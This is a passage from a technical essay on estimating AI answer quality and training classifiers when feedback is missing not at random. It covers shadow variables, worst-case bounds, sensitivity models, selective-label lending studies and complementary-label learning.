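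Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, give a condition under which this calculation is correct. The instrument must change the probability of silence by the same factor regardless of hidden influences. In the example, the request cuts silence by 18% for both good answers (from 94% to 77%) and bad ones (from 55% to 45%). Random assignment can't guarantee this. The same ratings also fit a total of 600 good answers, if the request cuts silence by 26% for good answers and only 5% for bad ones. Zhang and colleagues apply the method to a household survey in Botswana, where many people declined an HIV test. The survey assigned interviewers at random, so an interviewer's experience could affect whether someone agreed to the test but was unrelated to that person's HIV status.

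A *shadow variable* is related to quality but, among answers of the same quality, is unrelated to whether anyone gives feedback. Miao and colleagues illustrate it with a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers didn't return their assessments, possibly because of what they would have reported, but the researchers had a parent's report for every child. The parent's report probably resembles the teacher's but, among children the teacher would assess the same way, is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds.

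For ratings, the shadow variable could be an automatic checker that passes or flags all 1,000 answers. Suppose it passes 96 of the 120 answers rated good (80%) and 24 of the 80 rated bad (30%). If quality alone determines who gives feedback, the same percentages apply to the unrated answers. The three rows of the table now imply different results for the 800 unrated answers. The checker should pass 480 of them under the first row, 600 under the second and 360 under the third. If it passes 600, the second row is right. Miao and colleagues explain the general result by noting that, when the outcome and the shadow variable are both yes/no, the record supplies five independent equations for five unknowns.

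The assumption is fragile when both users and the checker notice mainly obvious errors. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 20% of good answers, and catches 70% of the bad answers that users rated but only 40% of the subtler bad ones they left unrated. If 480 of the 800 unrated answers are good, the checker passes 576 of the 800. An evaluator who assumes a 70% flag rate for all bad answers would calculate that 672 of the unrated answers are good, and put the total number of good answers, rated and unrated, at 792 instead of 600.

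Miao and colleagues point out that a yes/no shadow variable can't in general identify an outcome with three possible values, so a checker that only passes or flags answers wouldn't reveal how often each of four diagnoses is correct. *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (2026) likewise warns that a shadow variable makes identification possible but doesn't guarantee it, so analysts must check each case.

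Good shadow variables are especially scarce when the people choosing the cases are looking for the same thing as the analyst. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, considers a selector who scores cases to predict an outcome and uses the score to decide which outcomes will be observed. Any characteristic that affects the score also affects selection, so it can't serve as a shadow variable for that outcome. An overseer who looks for likely errors is in much the same position, since she decides where to look using the features that best predict an error. Bücker suggests searching for features that predict the outcome in a way the selector's score can't represent, such as a combination of two characteristics when the score only adds them up.

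Bücker's main example is a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applications and so observed repayment only for those. An earlier analysis had used months at the current address as a shadow variable because it had no detectable effect on acceptance, but it had almost no relation to repayment either. The analysis estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for applicants who would repay than for similar applicants who would not. The 95% range ran from 1.6 to about 630,000, and Bücker doesn't claim that it has exactly 95% coverage. None of the 13 characteristics the bank recorded would have been a usable shadow variable.

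Collecting more data helps only slowly when the connection is weak. In Bücker's simulations with a correlation of 0.05, a valid 95% range had finite limits in only 2% of samples of 500 cases and 7% of samples of 8,000.

Identification can also come from a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which, since each missing arrow is an assumption that some influence doesn't exist. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (Nabi and Bhattacharya, 2022) discusses a model in which no value directly affects whether it is recorded, although it may affect whether others are. For example, doctors may ask about smoking when they suspect bronchitis, and order a bronchitis test when a patient smokes. The data are missing not at random, but the full distribution is identified.

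For ratings, this assumption would rule out the main concern, that users comment on an answer, or fail to, because it is bad. It is also often impossible to test, though some other graph restrictions are testable. In one of Nabi and Bhattacharya's examples, with two yes/no variables, the record provides eight independent numbers and the model requires only seven, so the analyst can use the extra one to check the model. The 1,000 answers provide only two numbers for three unknowns, so they don't allow such a check.

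### When MNAR feedback can be ignored

MNAR feedback does not harm every estimate. Morikawa and colleagues study a condition weaker than MAR, which they call *completion-invariant missingness*. Each pattern of recorded and missing values has a probability given only the values it leaves visible. The condition holds if these probabilities add up to one for every possible complete case. Equivalently, filling each gap with a draw from the true distribution of the missing values, given the recorded ones, leaves the distribution of the complete data unchanged. Every MAR process satisfies the condition, and so do some MNAR processes.

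In an adaptation of one of their examples, a reviewer can run three checks on each answer, always in the same order. The results of the checks are independent, and half of all answers would pass each one. The reviewer completes all three checks on a random third of the answers. On the rest she stops early, at a point that depends on the unrecorded result of the third check. If the answer would pass that check, she stops after two checks with probability 1/2 and after one with probability 1/6. If it would fail, the two probabilities are swapped.

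The feedback is MNAR because when she stops depends on a result she never records. Even so, half of the fully checked answers pass the third check, the same proportion as in the whole set, because two distortions cancel out in the total. Three quarters of the answers on which she stopped after two checks would have passed the third, compared with one quarter of those on which she stopped after one.

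Morikawa and colleagues prove that under this condition, methods designed for MAR remain valid, with no loss of precision, for any feature of the complete data that can be identified from the record. This guarantee doesn't cover filling in individual values or describing one group of incomplete cases. An analyst who assumed a 50% pass rate for the answers with two completed checks would be wrong by 25 percentage points.

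The exception also requires at least two ways for a record to be incomplete. If there is only one, the condition is equivalent to MAR. This applies to the 1,000 answers, since each either has a rating or doesn't. In the second row of the table, the probabilities sum to 0.143 + 0.8 = 0.943 for a good answer and 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for a bad one. Both sums equal one only when users are equally likely to rate good and bad answers.

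With more complicated records, the condition can hold but is hard to confirm. Morikawa and colleagues offer a test, but it checks the condition together with an assumed model of the complete data, so a rejection doesn't show which of the two is wrong. In simulations with 2,000 cases, the test detected violations of the condition between 8% and 42% of the time, depending on their type and strength. When the condition held but the data had heavier tails than the assumed normal distribution, the test rejected every simulated dataset of that size.

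## Bounds on what the hidden errors could be

Users rated 120 of the 1,000 answers good and 80 bad, leaving 800 unrated. The true share of good answers must therefore lie between 12%, if all the unrated answers are bad, and 92%, if they are all good. These bounds require no assumption about why users stay silent. Manski (1989) introduced this approach in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, pointing out that if an outcome has known limits, its average has limits too, however selective the record is.

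Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, give bounds on the true average rating on a scale from 1 to M. If a share m of the ratings is missing and the recorded ones average ȳ, the true average lies between (1 − m)ȳ + m and (1 − m)ȳ + mM. For the three-point scores in the last section, which averaged 1.8 with 80% missing, the bounds are 1.16 and 2.76. For a given scale, the width of the interval, (M − 1)m, depends only on the share missing. The bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the recorded ratings.

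Worst-case bounds work well when almost nothing is missing. *Semantic Apertures* (2026) tested image recognition on 500 images. Only one response from a GPT model failed, so the paper could place that model's accuracy between 51.4% and 51.6%. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) used the same method on models that predict how 430 people answered questions. Its main analysis found a clear difference in 117 of 270 comparisons, and 102 of these remained clear under the worst case for the missing predictions. When 80% of the outcomes are missing, as with the user ratings, the bounds are rarely narrow enough to act on.

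### One assumption at a time

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends starting from the data alone, then adding assumptions and reporting how much each one narrows the range of possible answers. Readers can stop at the last assumption they believe. She contrasts this with sensitivity analysis, which starts from a model that gives a single answer and relaxes its most doubtful assumptions. Both approaches arrive at assumptions of intermediate strength, and both use a *sensitivity parameter*, a number that limits how far selection may depart from randomness and can't be estimated from the data.

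Suppose the odds that an answer is good differ by at most a factor of 2 between rated and unrated answers. The rated answers have odds of 120 to 80, or 1.5, so the odds for the unrated ones lie between 0.75 and 3. That means between 43% and 75% of the unrated answers are good, and between 46% and 72% of all answers are. The table shows how the range changes with the assumption.

| Assumption about the unrated answers | Good answers among the 800 unrated | Good answers among all 1,000 |
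|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 12–92% |
| Odds of being good within a factor of 6 of the rated answers' odds | 20–90% | 28–84% |
| Odds within a factor of 2 | 43–75% | 46–72% |
| Odds within a factor of 2, and no worse than the rated answers | 60–75% | 60–72% |
| Same odds as the rated answers (MAR) | 60% | 60% |

The fourth row adds the assumption that users are at least as likely to rate an answer when it is bad as when it is good. This assumption rules out all values below 60% without requiring a new number.

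Limiting the factor to 2 is a strong restriction. It excludes both MNAR possibilities from the last section, because having 90% of the unrated answers be good requires a factor of 6, and having 30% be good requires a factor of 3.5.

Analysts can also calculate a conclusion's *tipping point*, the smallest departure from randomness that would overturn it. For the claim that more than half of all answers are good, the tipping point is a factor of 1.66. Someone who finds that much selection plausible shouldn't accept the claim.

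Random assignment can narrow the range without any such factor. In the last section's example, the 500 randomly chosen answers that carried a rating request received 96 good ratings and 44 bad, so the worst-case bounds are 19% and 91%. The other 500 received 24 good ratings and 36 bad, so their bounds are 5% and 93%. Apart from chance, both halves contain the same share of good answers, so that share must fall within both ranges, between 19% and 91%. The gain is small, but it doesn't depend on the further condition that Zhang and colleagues needed to reach a single figure.

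### What each sensitivity parameter limits

Statisticians have several models that limit how strong selection can be, and a "factor of 2" means something different in each. They developed most of these models for treatment effects, where the missing outcome is how a treated person would have fared without treatment, or how an untreated person would have fared with it. Here, being rated takes the place of being treated.

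An *exponential tilt* relates the distribution of the missing scores to that of the recorded ones:

f(y | unrated) = f(y | rated) e^(γy) / E(e^(γY) | rated).

Each extra point on the score multiplies the odds of silence by e^γ, so MAR corresponds to γ = 0. The tilt is a special case of a model by Robins, Rotnitzky and Scharfstein (1999) that allows any chosen function of y in place of e^(γy). For the three-point scores, letting e^γ range from 1/2 to 2 gives an average between 1.53 and 2.12. For any nonzero γ, the odds of silence either rise or fall along the whole scale, so the tilt can't represent users who rate mainly the best and worst answers, a pattern that Chen and colleagues note in online product reviews.

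*Delta adjustment* shifts the missing outcomes by a fixed amount δ. For good and bad answers, analysts usually shift the log odds:

logit P(good | unrated) = logit P(good | rated) + δ.

With only two possible outcomes, this is the same as the exponential tilt, and δ = log 2 corresponds to the factor of 2 in the table above. It is a pattern-mixture method, a family that Chen and colleagues trace to Rubin (1987) and Little (1994). *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) uses it where human readers skipped some regions of the slides, varying δ from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25. In our example, the same range would put the share of good answers between 25% and 85%.

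*Rosenbaum's model*, originally for studies that match treated people with similar untreated ones, compares two cases with the same recorded features. If e_i and e_j are their true chances of receiving a rating, which may depend on something unrecorded, the model requires

1/Γ ≤ [e_i/(1 − e_i)] / [e_j/(1 − e_j)] ≤ Γ.

The *marginal sensitivity model* comes from Tan (2006), in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*. It compares each case with the average for its recorded features instead of with another case. If e(x) is the average chance of a rating among answers with features x, and e(x, u) is the chance once the analyst also knows the hidden influence u, then

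1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u)/(1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

With Λ = 2, the odds for good answers can be as low as half the average while those for bad answers are as high as twice the average, so the odds for two similar answers can differ by up to a factor of 4. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) explains that Rosenbaum's Γ limits the ratio between the extremes, whereas Λ limits how far each extreme lies from the average.

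| Model | What a limit of 2 allows | Good answers among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt or delta adjustment | Odds of being good up to twice as high or half as high among unrated answers | 46–72% |
| Rosenbaum | Odds of a rating up to twice as high for one answer as for another with the same features | 46–72% |
| Tan | Odds of a rating up to twice as high or half as high as the average for the same features | 36–76% |

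At the lower end of Tan's range, users rate 33.3% of good answers and 12.5% of bad ones. This is the third possibility from the last section, which the other two models rule out at this limit.

Tan gives an example in which a little selection could account for an entire effect. After adjustment for income, 70.0% of drinkers and 58.3% of non-drinkers in a made-up population have headaches. With Λ = 1.5, the headache rate could be as low as 64.5% if everyone drank and as high as 66.9% if nobody did, so drinking might have no effect.

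Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, show that a popular method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2019) gives ranges that are too wide because it allows rating rates that contradict the recorded data. On the 1,000 answers with Λ = 2, that method gives 33% to 82% instead of 36% to 76%. To reach 82%, it weights each good rating by 9 and each bad one by 3, so the 200 rated answers stand for 1,320 answers when only 1,000 exist. Dorn and Guo warn that such a range could lead an analyst to decide wrongly that a sound result is fragile.

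### An interval for accuracy from rejected options

Rejected options allow a similar calculation, although Yin and colleagues don't make it. The bias formula from earlier, q = 1 − π(1 − A), rearranges to

A = 1 − (1 − q)/π,

where q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the rejected option and π is the catch probability. Suppose that K = 4 and q = 0.96. The uniform assumption sets π at 1/3 and gives an estimated accuracy of 0.88.

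With no limit on π, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 0.96. It can't exceed q, because the system is certainly wrong on the 4% of questions where the rejected answer is its own. If π were 0.04, the system would always be wrong and overseers would catch one error in 25.

If π is within a factor of 2 of 1/3, it lies between 1/6 and 2/3, and the accuracy lies between 0.76 and 0.94. The estimated error rate of 12% can double or halve, so the accuracy interval extends twice as far below the estimate of 0.88 as above it. The tipping point for a claim of at least 80% accuracy is π = 0.2, so the claim fails if overseers catch fewer than one error in five instead of the assumed one in three.

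The earlier comparison of ten models with students suggests how much π might vary in practice. The value would have been as low as 0.12 for an overseer who always rejected the least tempting wrong option, and as high as 0.59 for one who always rejected the most tempting. These limits put accuracy between 0.67 and 0.93.

| Assumption about π | Accuracy when q = 0.96 |
|---|---|
| None | 0–0.96 |
| Between 0.12 and 0.59 | 0.67–0.93 |
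| Between 1/6 and 2/3 | 0.76–0.94 |
| Exactly 1/3 | 0.88 |

Only the first of these limits guarantees that the interval contains the true accuracy. A system that is right 60% of the time also has q = 0.96 if π = 0.1, and 0.60 lies outside the other two ranges. An evaluator who reports 0.76 to 0.94 is therefore still making a claim about how overseers choose which errors to reveal.

The intervals also ignore sampling error. With 300 labels, adding the usual 95% margin at each end widens the interval 0.76–0.94 to about 0.63–0.97. With 30,000 labels, the interval widens only to about 0.75–0.94.

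Comparing two systems requires a weaker assumption than estimating either one's accuracy. Suppose a second system avoids the rejected option on 92% of questions, which gives an estimated accuracy of 0.76. Its answer matches the rejected option on 8% of questions, twice the first system's 4%. Apart from sampling error, the first system is therefore better if overseers are less than twice as likely to catch an error by the second system as one by the first. An evaluator can judge the ratio of these two probabilities from how similar the systems are, without knowing either probability.

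### Bounds on algorithms when people select the outcomes

Lenders learn whether an applicant defaults only if they make the loan. Evaluators who rely on user ratings have the same problem, as do courts that decide on bail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) derives bounds on how well an algorithm predicts outcomes in such settings.

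Let μ(x) be the default rate among funded applications with recorded features x, and e(x) the share of such applications that receive funding. The unknown quantity is δ(x), the difference between the default rate that unfunded applications would have had and μ(x). The default rate for all applications with those features is

μ(x) + [1 − e(x)] δ(x).

Setting δ(x) to zero amounts to MAR, and allowing every possible value gives Manski's bounds. For bounds between these extremes, an analyst might use either a related outcome that is always recorded, such as credit card default, or the random assignment of cases to decision makers. Rambachan and colleagues mainly use a third option, *outcome bounds*, in which they assume that the default rate among unfunded applications is between Γ_low and Γ_high times the rate among similar funded ones.

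This limits the outcomes instead of the decisions. Rambachan and colleagues argue that Rosenbaum's and Tan's models are hard to apply to human choices, especially when several people are involved. For example, a loan goes ahead only if the bank offers it and the applicant, who may have a better offer elsewhere, accepts. Rambachan and colleagues also show that each of the two models implies outcome bounds for particular values of Γ_low and Γ_high, so analysts can translate between them.

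However, limiting a rate by a factor gives different bounds depending on whether the analyst counts good or bad answers, while limiting the odds gives the same bounds either way. For the 1,000 answers, a factor of 2 on the share of bad answers puts the share of good ones between 28% and 76%. The same factor on the share of good answers puts it between 36% and 92%.

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications were funded, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. They trained a credit score on funded applications and tested it on others. They assumed throughout that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as similar funded ones (Γ_low = 1).

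With Γ_high = 1, the score's mean squared error was 0.143. With Γ_high = 2, it could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182. The change in the error matters more than its level. The level is puzzling because, at a default rate of 2%, a score that gave everybody zero risk would have an error of only 0.02. The researchers also calculated the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The area was 0.637 under MAR and between 0.575 and 0.705 with Γ_high = 1.5.

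The method can also show which comparisons depend on selection. The squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. That gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were up to 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. The two groups were already close on the ranking measure (0.616 and 0.603), and their ranges overlapped almost entirely at Γ_high = 1.25. If the bank funded only the least risky third, a score that allowed for Γ_high = 2 would reverse the decision on 10.1% of applications.

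An analyst can sometimes choose between algorithms even though neither one's accuracy is identified. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the *fairness–accuracy frontier*, the set of algorithms for which any gain in accuracy for one group would reduce accuracy for the other or fairness between them. They measure inaccuracy by the rate of wrong decisions, and unfairness by the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions.

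They place no restriction on how people select the outcomes. They test whether any possible set of hidden outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes are. This is easier because their fairness measure uses the rate of positive decisions, which doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. The October 2026 draft contains no empirical application.

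We can sometimes know that a change would reduce errors even when some outcomes are unknown. Suppose a filter passes all 120 answers on some topic, and users have rated 100 of them, 80 as bad. Depending on the 20 unrated answers, between 80 and 100 of the 120 are bad. That is at least two-thirds, so blocking the topic would produce fewer wrong decisions than passing it.

### Narrowing the range with automatic judgments

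Chen and colleagues narrow Manski's bounds by using a language model's judgment of each conversation as a *weak shadow variable*. Unlike the shadow variables in the last section, a weak one doesn't have to be informative enough to identify the average. If the judgments are poor, the bounds are wider.

They tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models playing customers decided which ratings would go missing. Using the models' judgments narrowed the worst-case range for the average rating from 2.05 points to 0.23. The midpoint of the narrower range was off by 0.06 points on average, a smaller error than that of any standard correction they tried, including Heckman's. Yes/no questions about whether the customer's problem was solved worked best, giving ranges 0.16 wide on average.

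The method depends on the judgment having no separate connection with silence, so Chen and colleagues add a sensitivity parameter ρ for violations. Let w(y) be the odds of silence for conversations with true rating y, and u(f, y) the odds for those that also received judgment f. They assume

e^(−ρ) w(y) ≤ u(f, y) ≤ e^ρ w(y).

In the last section, relying on a checker that missed the subtler errors gave an estimate of 79% good answers when the true share was 60%. With e^ρ = 2, the range is 44% to 92%, which includes the true share but loses most of the precision that the checker seemed to provide.

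Other sources of uncertainty in an evaluation can be larger than selection. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that, as long as some people's demographic labels remained, hiding the others changed an audit's recommendation less often than rerunning the whole audit with a new random seed did. This also held for matched cases in which the labels were missing not at random.

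### Choosing the limit

A factor of 2 can look as arbitrary as the uniform assumption it replaces. Reporting the tipping point avoids part of this objection because readers can judge whether that much selection is plausible, though they still need something to compare it with.

One common benchmark for a tipping point is the influence of a recorded feature. Suppose a third of the 1,000 answers concern programming, and users rate 30% of those and 15% of the rest. The odds of a rating are then about 1.7 times as high for programming answers as for answers in general. In Tan's model, the claim that more than half of all answers are good has a tipping point of Λ = 1.31. A hidden influence weaker than that of the topic could overturn the claim, so the analyst should treat it as fragile. If the tipping point had been 5, the comparison would have been somewhat reassuring.

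The comparison may be too cautious, because a feature that affects who gives ratings causes bias only if it is also related to quality. The greater danger is that it is not cautious enough, because the hidden influence on a user's feedback is often how easy the error is to notice, and topic and length may be poor predictors of that. In that case, a weak effect of the recorded features shows only that the developer recorded features with little influence on feedback.

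An experiment by Chen and colleagues offers a more direct benchmark. Among conversations with the same true rating, the model's judgment changed the chance of a response by less than 4.5 percentage points. About half of the customers responded, so a change of that size multiplies the odds by roughly 1.2. In the version of the checker example with a point estimate of 84%, a limit of 1.2 gives a range of 78% to 90%. But the customers who chose whether to respond were language models, and real customers might behave differently.

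If users never notice a certain type of error, the odds that they report it are zero, and no finite value of Γ in Rosenbaum's model or Λ in Tan's is large enough to allow for this. Outcome bounds can still cover this case because they limit how common the errors are among the unrated answers, but the right limit can't be estimated from the ratings.

Another weakness of benchmarks for π is that the catch probability depends on the system as well as the overseer. An evaluator could measure it by asking overseers to reject options on questions with known answers. The result would apply to other questions only if the system's mistakes and the overseers' choices followed the same pattern on them. Questions that nobody can answer in full are probably harder and their errors less obvious, which would tend to make π lower than the benchmark and the true accuracy lower than the interval implies.

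## Learning from rejected options when the choice is biased

A developer can often train a system on rejections without knowing the catch probability, which an evaluator needs to estimate accuracy from the same data. The developer still has to turn "not this one" into a penalty on the model's answers, and the right penalty depends on how people choose what to reject. Researchers have studied several assumptions about that choice, from an equal chance of rejection for every wrong option to chances that vary from item to item. Most of this work concerns image recognition, so the examples here use photographs of cats, dogs and lorries.

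### Uniform choice

Training normally minimizes a *loss*, a number that is small when the model gives the right class a high probability p. A common choice is −ln p. Nobody can calculate it for a photograph whose class is unknown, but under the uniform assumption a developer can estimate its average without bias from rejections alone. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* gives a formula that works for any loss. Let ℓ_j be the loss if class j were right. When an annotator rejects class r, the developer uses

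ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_K − (K − 1)ℓ_r.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and the model gives probabilities of 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to lorry. The three losses are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, which add up to 4.27. If the annotator says "not dog", the formula gives 4.27 − 2 × 1.61 = 1.05. If the annotator says "not lorry", it gives −0.34. Each answer comes up half the time, so the average is 0.36, which is the loss for "cat", even though nobody told the developer that the photograph shows one.

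Ishida and colleagues had already proved a result of this kind in 2017 for losses in which the penalties for a score and its negative add up to one. They also proved that the trained classifier approaches the best one in its family at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of rejections. Ordinary labels give the same rate, but the error bound for rejections grows quickly with the number of classes, K. Even its slower-growing term is proportional to K − 1, so keeping that term constant while going from three classes to ten takes about 20 times as many rejections. In their experiments on handwritten digits, with 500 training images per class and a simple linear model, accuracy fell from 95% with three classes to 57% with ten.

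An unbiased estimate of the loss can still work poorly for training. The −0.34 above is impossible as a loss, and a flexible neural network can push the total further below zero by giving rejected classes tiny probabilities, without getting better at finding the right one. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* reports that overfitting often began almost as soon as the training loss turned negative. One remedy is to take the absolute value of the part of the loss that should never be negative. This introduces a bias that disappears as the amount of data grows.

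*Q&A Label Learning* (2023) distinguishes between annotators who reject an arbitrary unsuitable class and those who reject the least suitable one. The uniform assumption describes only the first kind. When the assumption fails, the effect on a classifier's accuracy varies a great deal. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* tested this on handwritten digits with artificial labels. When rejections were biased instead of uniform, the accuracy of one version of the any-loss method fell from 86% to 46%, while another version's fell only from 96% to 95%. The 2017 method's accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. These figures come from a network designed for images. With a simpler network, the second any-loss version lost 22 points instead of one.

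### A separate rule for each class

Yu and colleagues allow the choice to depend on the true class. They collect the probabilities in a *transition matrix* Q, whose entry Q_ij is the chance that an annotator rejects class j when class i is right. The diagonal is zero because nobody rejects the right class. A possible matrix for the three classes is:

| True class | "Not cat" | "Not dog" | "Not lorry" |
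|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Dog | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lorry | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Their method, *forward correction*, trains the model to predict what annotators will reject:

1. The model gives each class a probability, say 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for lorry. Call this list g.
2. The matrix converts these into probabilities of each rejection, q = Qᵀg. "Not lorry", for example, has probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.73. "Not cat" has 0.15 and "not dog" 0.12.
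3. The loss depends on the probability of the rejection that the annotator actually made. For "not lorry", it is −ln 0.73, or 0.31.

After training, the developer discards the conversion and uses g to classify new photographs. Yu and colleagues prove that, if Q is invertible, minimizing this loss gives the same optimal classifier as training on ordinary labels. Invertibility means the rejection probabilities determine the class probabilities.

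With the same numbers, the classifier can give wrong answers if the developer assumes uniform choice instead. Suppose that, among blurred photographs that all look alike, 70% are cats, 20% dogs and 10% lorries. Annotators reject "cat" for 15% of them and "dog" for 12%. Under the uniform assumption, the class that annotators reject least often is the most likely one, so the classifier answers "dog". It doesn't make this mistake on clear photographs of cats, because annotators never reject "cat" for them but sometimes reject each of the other two classes.

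To correct for the bias, the developer has to know the matrix. Yu and colleagues estimate it from a small set of photographs whose class is beyond doubt, perhaps ten per class. They train a model to predict rejections, and its predictions for a photograph that is certainly a cat give the cat row of the matrix. This method requires accurate probabilities, but Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Consistent Multi-Label Classification under Inexact Supervision* that neural networks are usually overconfident. The method also requires annotators to treat an unclear photograph of a cat exactly as they treat a clear one.

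### When cats and dogs get the same label

Suppose annotators say "not lorry" for every cat and every dog, and reject "cat" or "dog" equally often for lorries. All these rejections are true, but the rows of the matrix for cats and dogs are identical, so the matrix has no inverse. For any photograph, the chance of "not lorry" equals the chance that it shows a cat plus the chance that it shows a dog, and the labels contain no information about how to divide that sum. Labelling more photographs makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't help to divide it. If the classes are equally common, a classifier can learn to recognize every lorry but has to guess between cats and dogs, which limits its accuracy to two-thirds.

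Yu and colleagues report good results even with a matrix that has no inverse, as long as annotators sometimes reject every class. The lorry example meets that condition, since annotators reject "cat" and "dog" for lorries, so the condition can't always be enough.

Now suppose annotators reject the other animal for 10% of cat and dog photographs and "lorry" for the remaining 90%. The choice is still far from uniform, but a model can learn to tell the two animals apart with enough data. Only one animal photograph in ten has a label that helps distinguish cats from dogs, compared with one in two under uniform choice, so the developer needs about five times as many labels. If the rate were 1%, the developer would need about 50 times as many as under uniform choice.

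An even more biased rule gives better data than uniform choice when the rule is known. If annotators say "not dog" for every cat, "not lorry" for every dog and "not cat" for every lorry, each label identifies the class. Someone who doesn't know the rule can't tell the class, because the reverse rule ("not lorry" for cats, "not cat" for dogs, "not dog" for lorries) fits the same labels equally well. Under the reverse rule, the photographs marked "not dog" are the lorries. A few ordinary labels would show which rule the annotators used, but collecting more rejections would not.

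| How annotators choose | Uncertainty about the class after one rejection | What unlimited rejections reveal if the developer knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 1 bit | All three classes |
| "Not lorry" for every cat and dog | 0.67 bits | Lorries only |
| "Not lorry" for 90% of cats and dogs | 0.86 bits | All three classes |
| "Not dog" for cats, "not lorry" for dogs, "not cat" for lorries | 0 bits | All three classes |

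Bias in the choice is therefore harmless in itself. Training requires the rows of the matrix to differ and the developer to know them. If some photographs are ambiguous, recovering the class probabilities also requires that no row be a weighted average of the others. Otherwise, a photograph that certainly shows a dog could produce the same rejections as one that might show either a cat or a lorry.

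The middle column of the table shows why average informativeness is an unreliable guide. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately bias the choice to improve training. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, they prove a lower limit on a classifier's error that falls as the remaining uncertainty falls. The rule that makes cats and dogs inseparable leaves less uncertainty than uniform choice (0.67 bits against 1), so it is better by that measure. But the measure averages over all the classes, so a gain on lorries can hide a complete failure to separate cats from dogs. A lower limit on error also doesn't guarantee that any classifier reaches it.

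### Selected completely at random

*Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* proposes the *selected completely at random* assumption, which requires neither uniform choice nor a set of clear examples. Each class k has a constant c_k, the chance that a photograph *not* of class k receives the label "not k". The constants can differ, so annotators might reject "lorry" for 60% of all non-lorries and "cat" for only 10% of all non-cats. But every photograph of a dog or a lorry must then have the same 10% chance of being labelled "not cat". The assumption fits a procedure in which a computer picks a class and an annotator answers yes or no. It doesn't fit the annotators who say "not lorry" for every animal, because they say "not cat" only about lorries.

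The assumption lets the number of labels vary between photographs, but it is not simply weaker than a transition matrix, because a matrix lets the choice depend on the true class. If every photograph had exactly one label, the constants would all have to be equal, for the same reason that the doctor's four rejection probabilities had to be equal in the medical example, and the assumption would reduce to uniform choice.

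The correction works by subtraction. Photographs marked "not cat" are a fair sample of all the non-cats. If π_k is the share of photographs in class k, and ℓ is the loss for answering "k", then

π_k × (average ℓ for class k) = (average ℓ for all photographs) − (1 − π_k) × (average ℓ for photographs marked "not k").

For example, suppose a third of the photographs are cats, and the loss for answering "cat" averages 2.0 over all photographs and 2.8 over those marked "not cat". The right-hand side is 2.0 − (2/3) × 2.8 = 0.13. Dividing by 1/3, the share of cats, gives an average loss of 0.4 on the cats, even though no photograph was labelled "cat". The method, called SCARCE, repeats this for every class and trains a yes/no classifier for each.

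The developer has to know what share of the photographs are cats. The developer can work out only the product c_k(1 − π_k) from the labels, so finding the share takes a further assumption. The usual one, *irreducibility*, is roughly that some kinds of photograph are never cats. In the main tests, the researchers gave SCARCE the true shares. It reached 97% accuracy on the digits with uniform rejections and 96% with the biased ones that had reduced another method to 46%. Small errors in the shares did little harm, but large ones reduced accuracy. SCARCE also outperformed its competitors on labels from crowd workers, even though the researchers say those labels don't follow any of the assumptions described so far.

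### When the choice depends on the photograph

When people reject the most obviously wrong option, their choice depends on the particular photograph as well as its class. Such choices are *instance-dependent*, and a transition matrix may not show this at all.

Suppose a third of the cats look like dogs, and annotators always say "not lorry" for those. For the other cats, they say "not dog" three-quarters of the time and "not lorry" otherwise. They follow the same pattern for dogs, with the two animals swapped, and for lorries they reject cat and dog equally often. Cats overall then get "not dog" and "not lorry" equally often, so the matrix is exactly uniform and a developer who measured it perfectly would find no bias. Yet the dog-like cats and the cat-like dogs all get the label "not lorry", so the model can tell them apart only if what it learns from clear photographs also applies to them.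 Checking the annotators on clear photographs wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would show them saying "not dog" for 75% of cats.

If the choice of which wrong label to reveal can vary without limit, even unlimited data give only bounds on how common each class is. Suppose that, among photographs that look the same to the model, 90% carry the label "not lorry", 6% "not dog" and 4% "not cat". Since these labels are true, at most 10% of the photographs are lorries, at most 94% are dogs and at most 96% are cats. Any mixture within those limits is possible.

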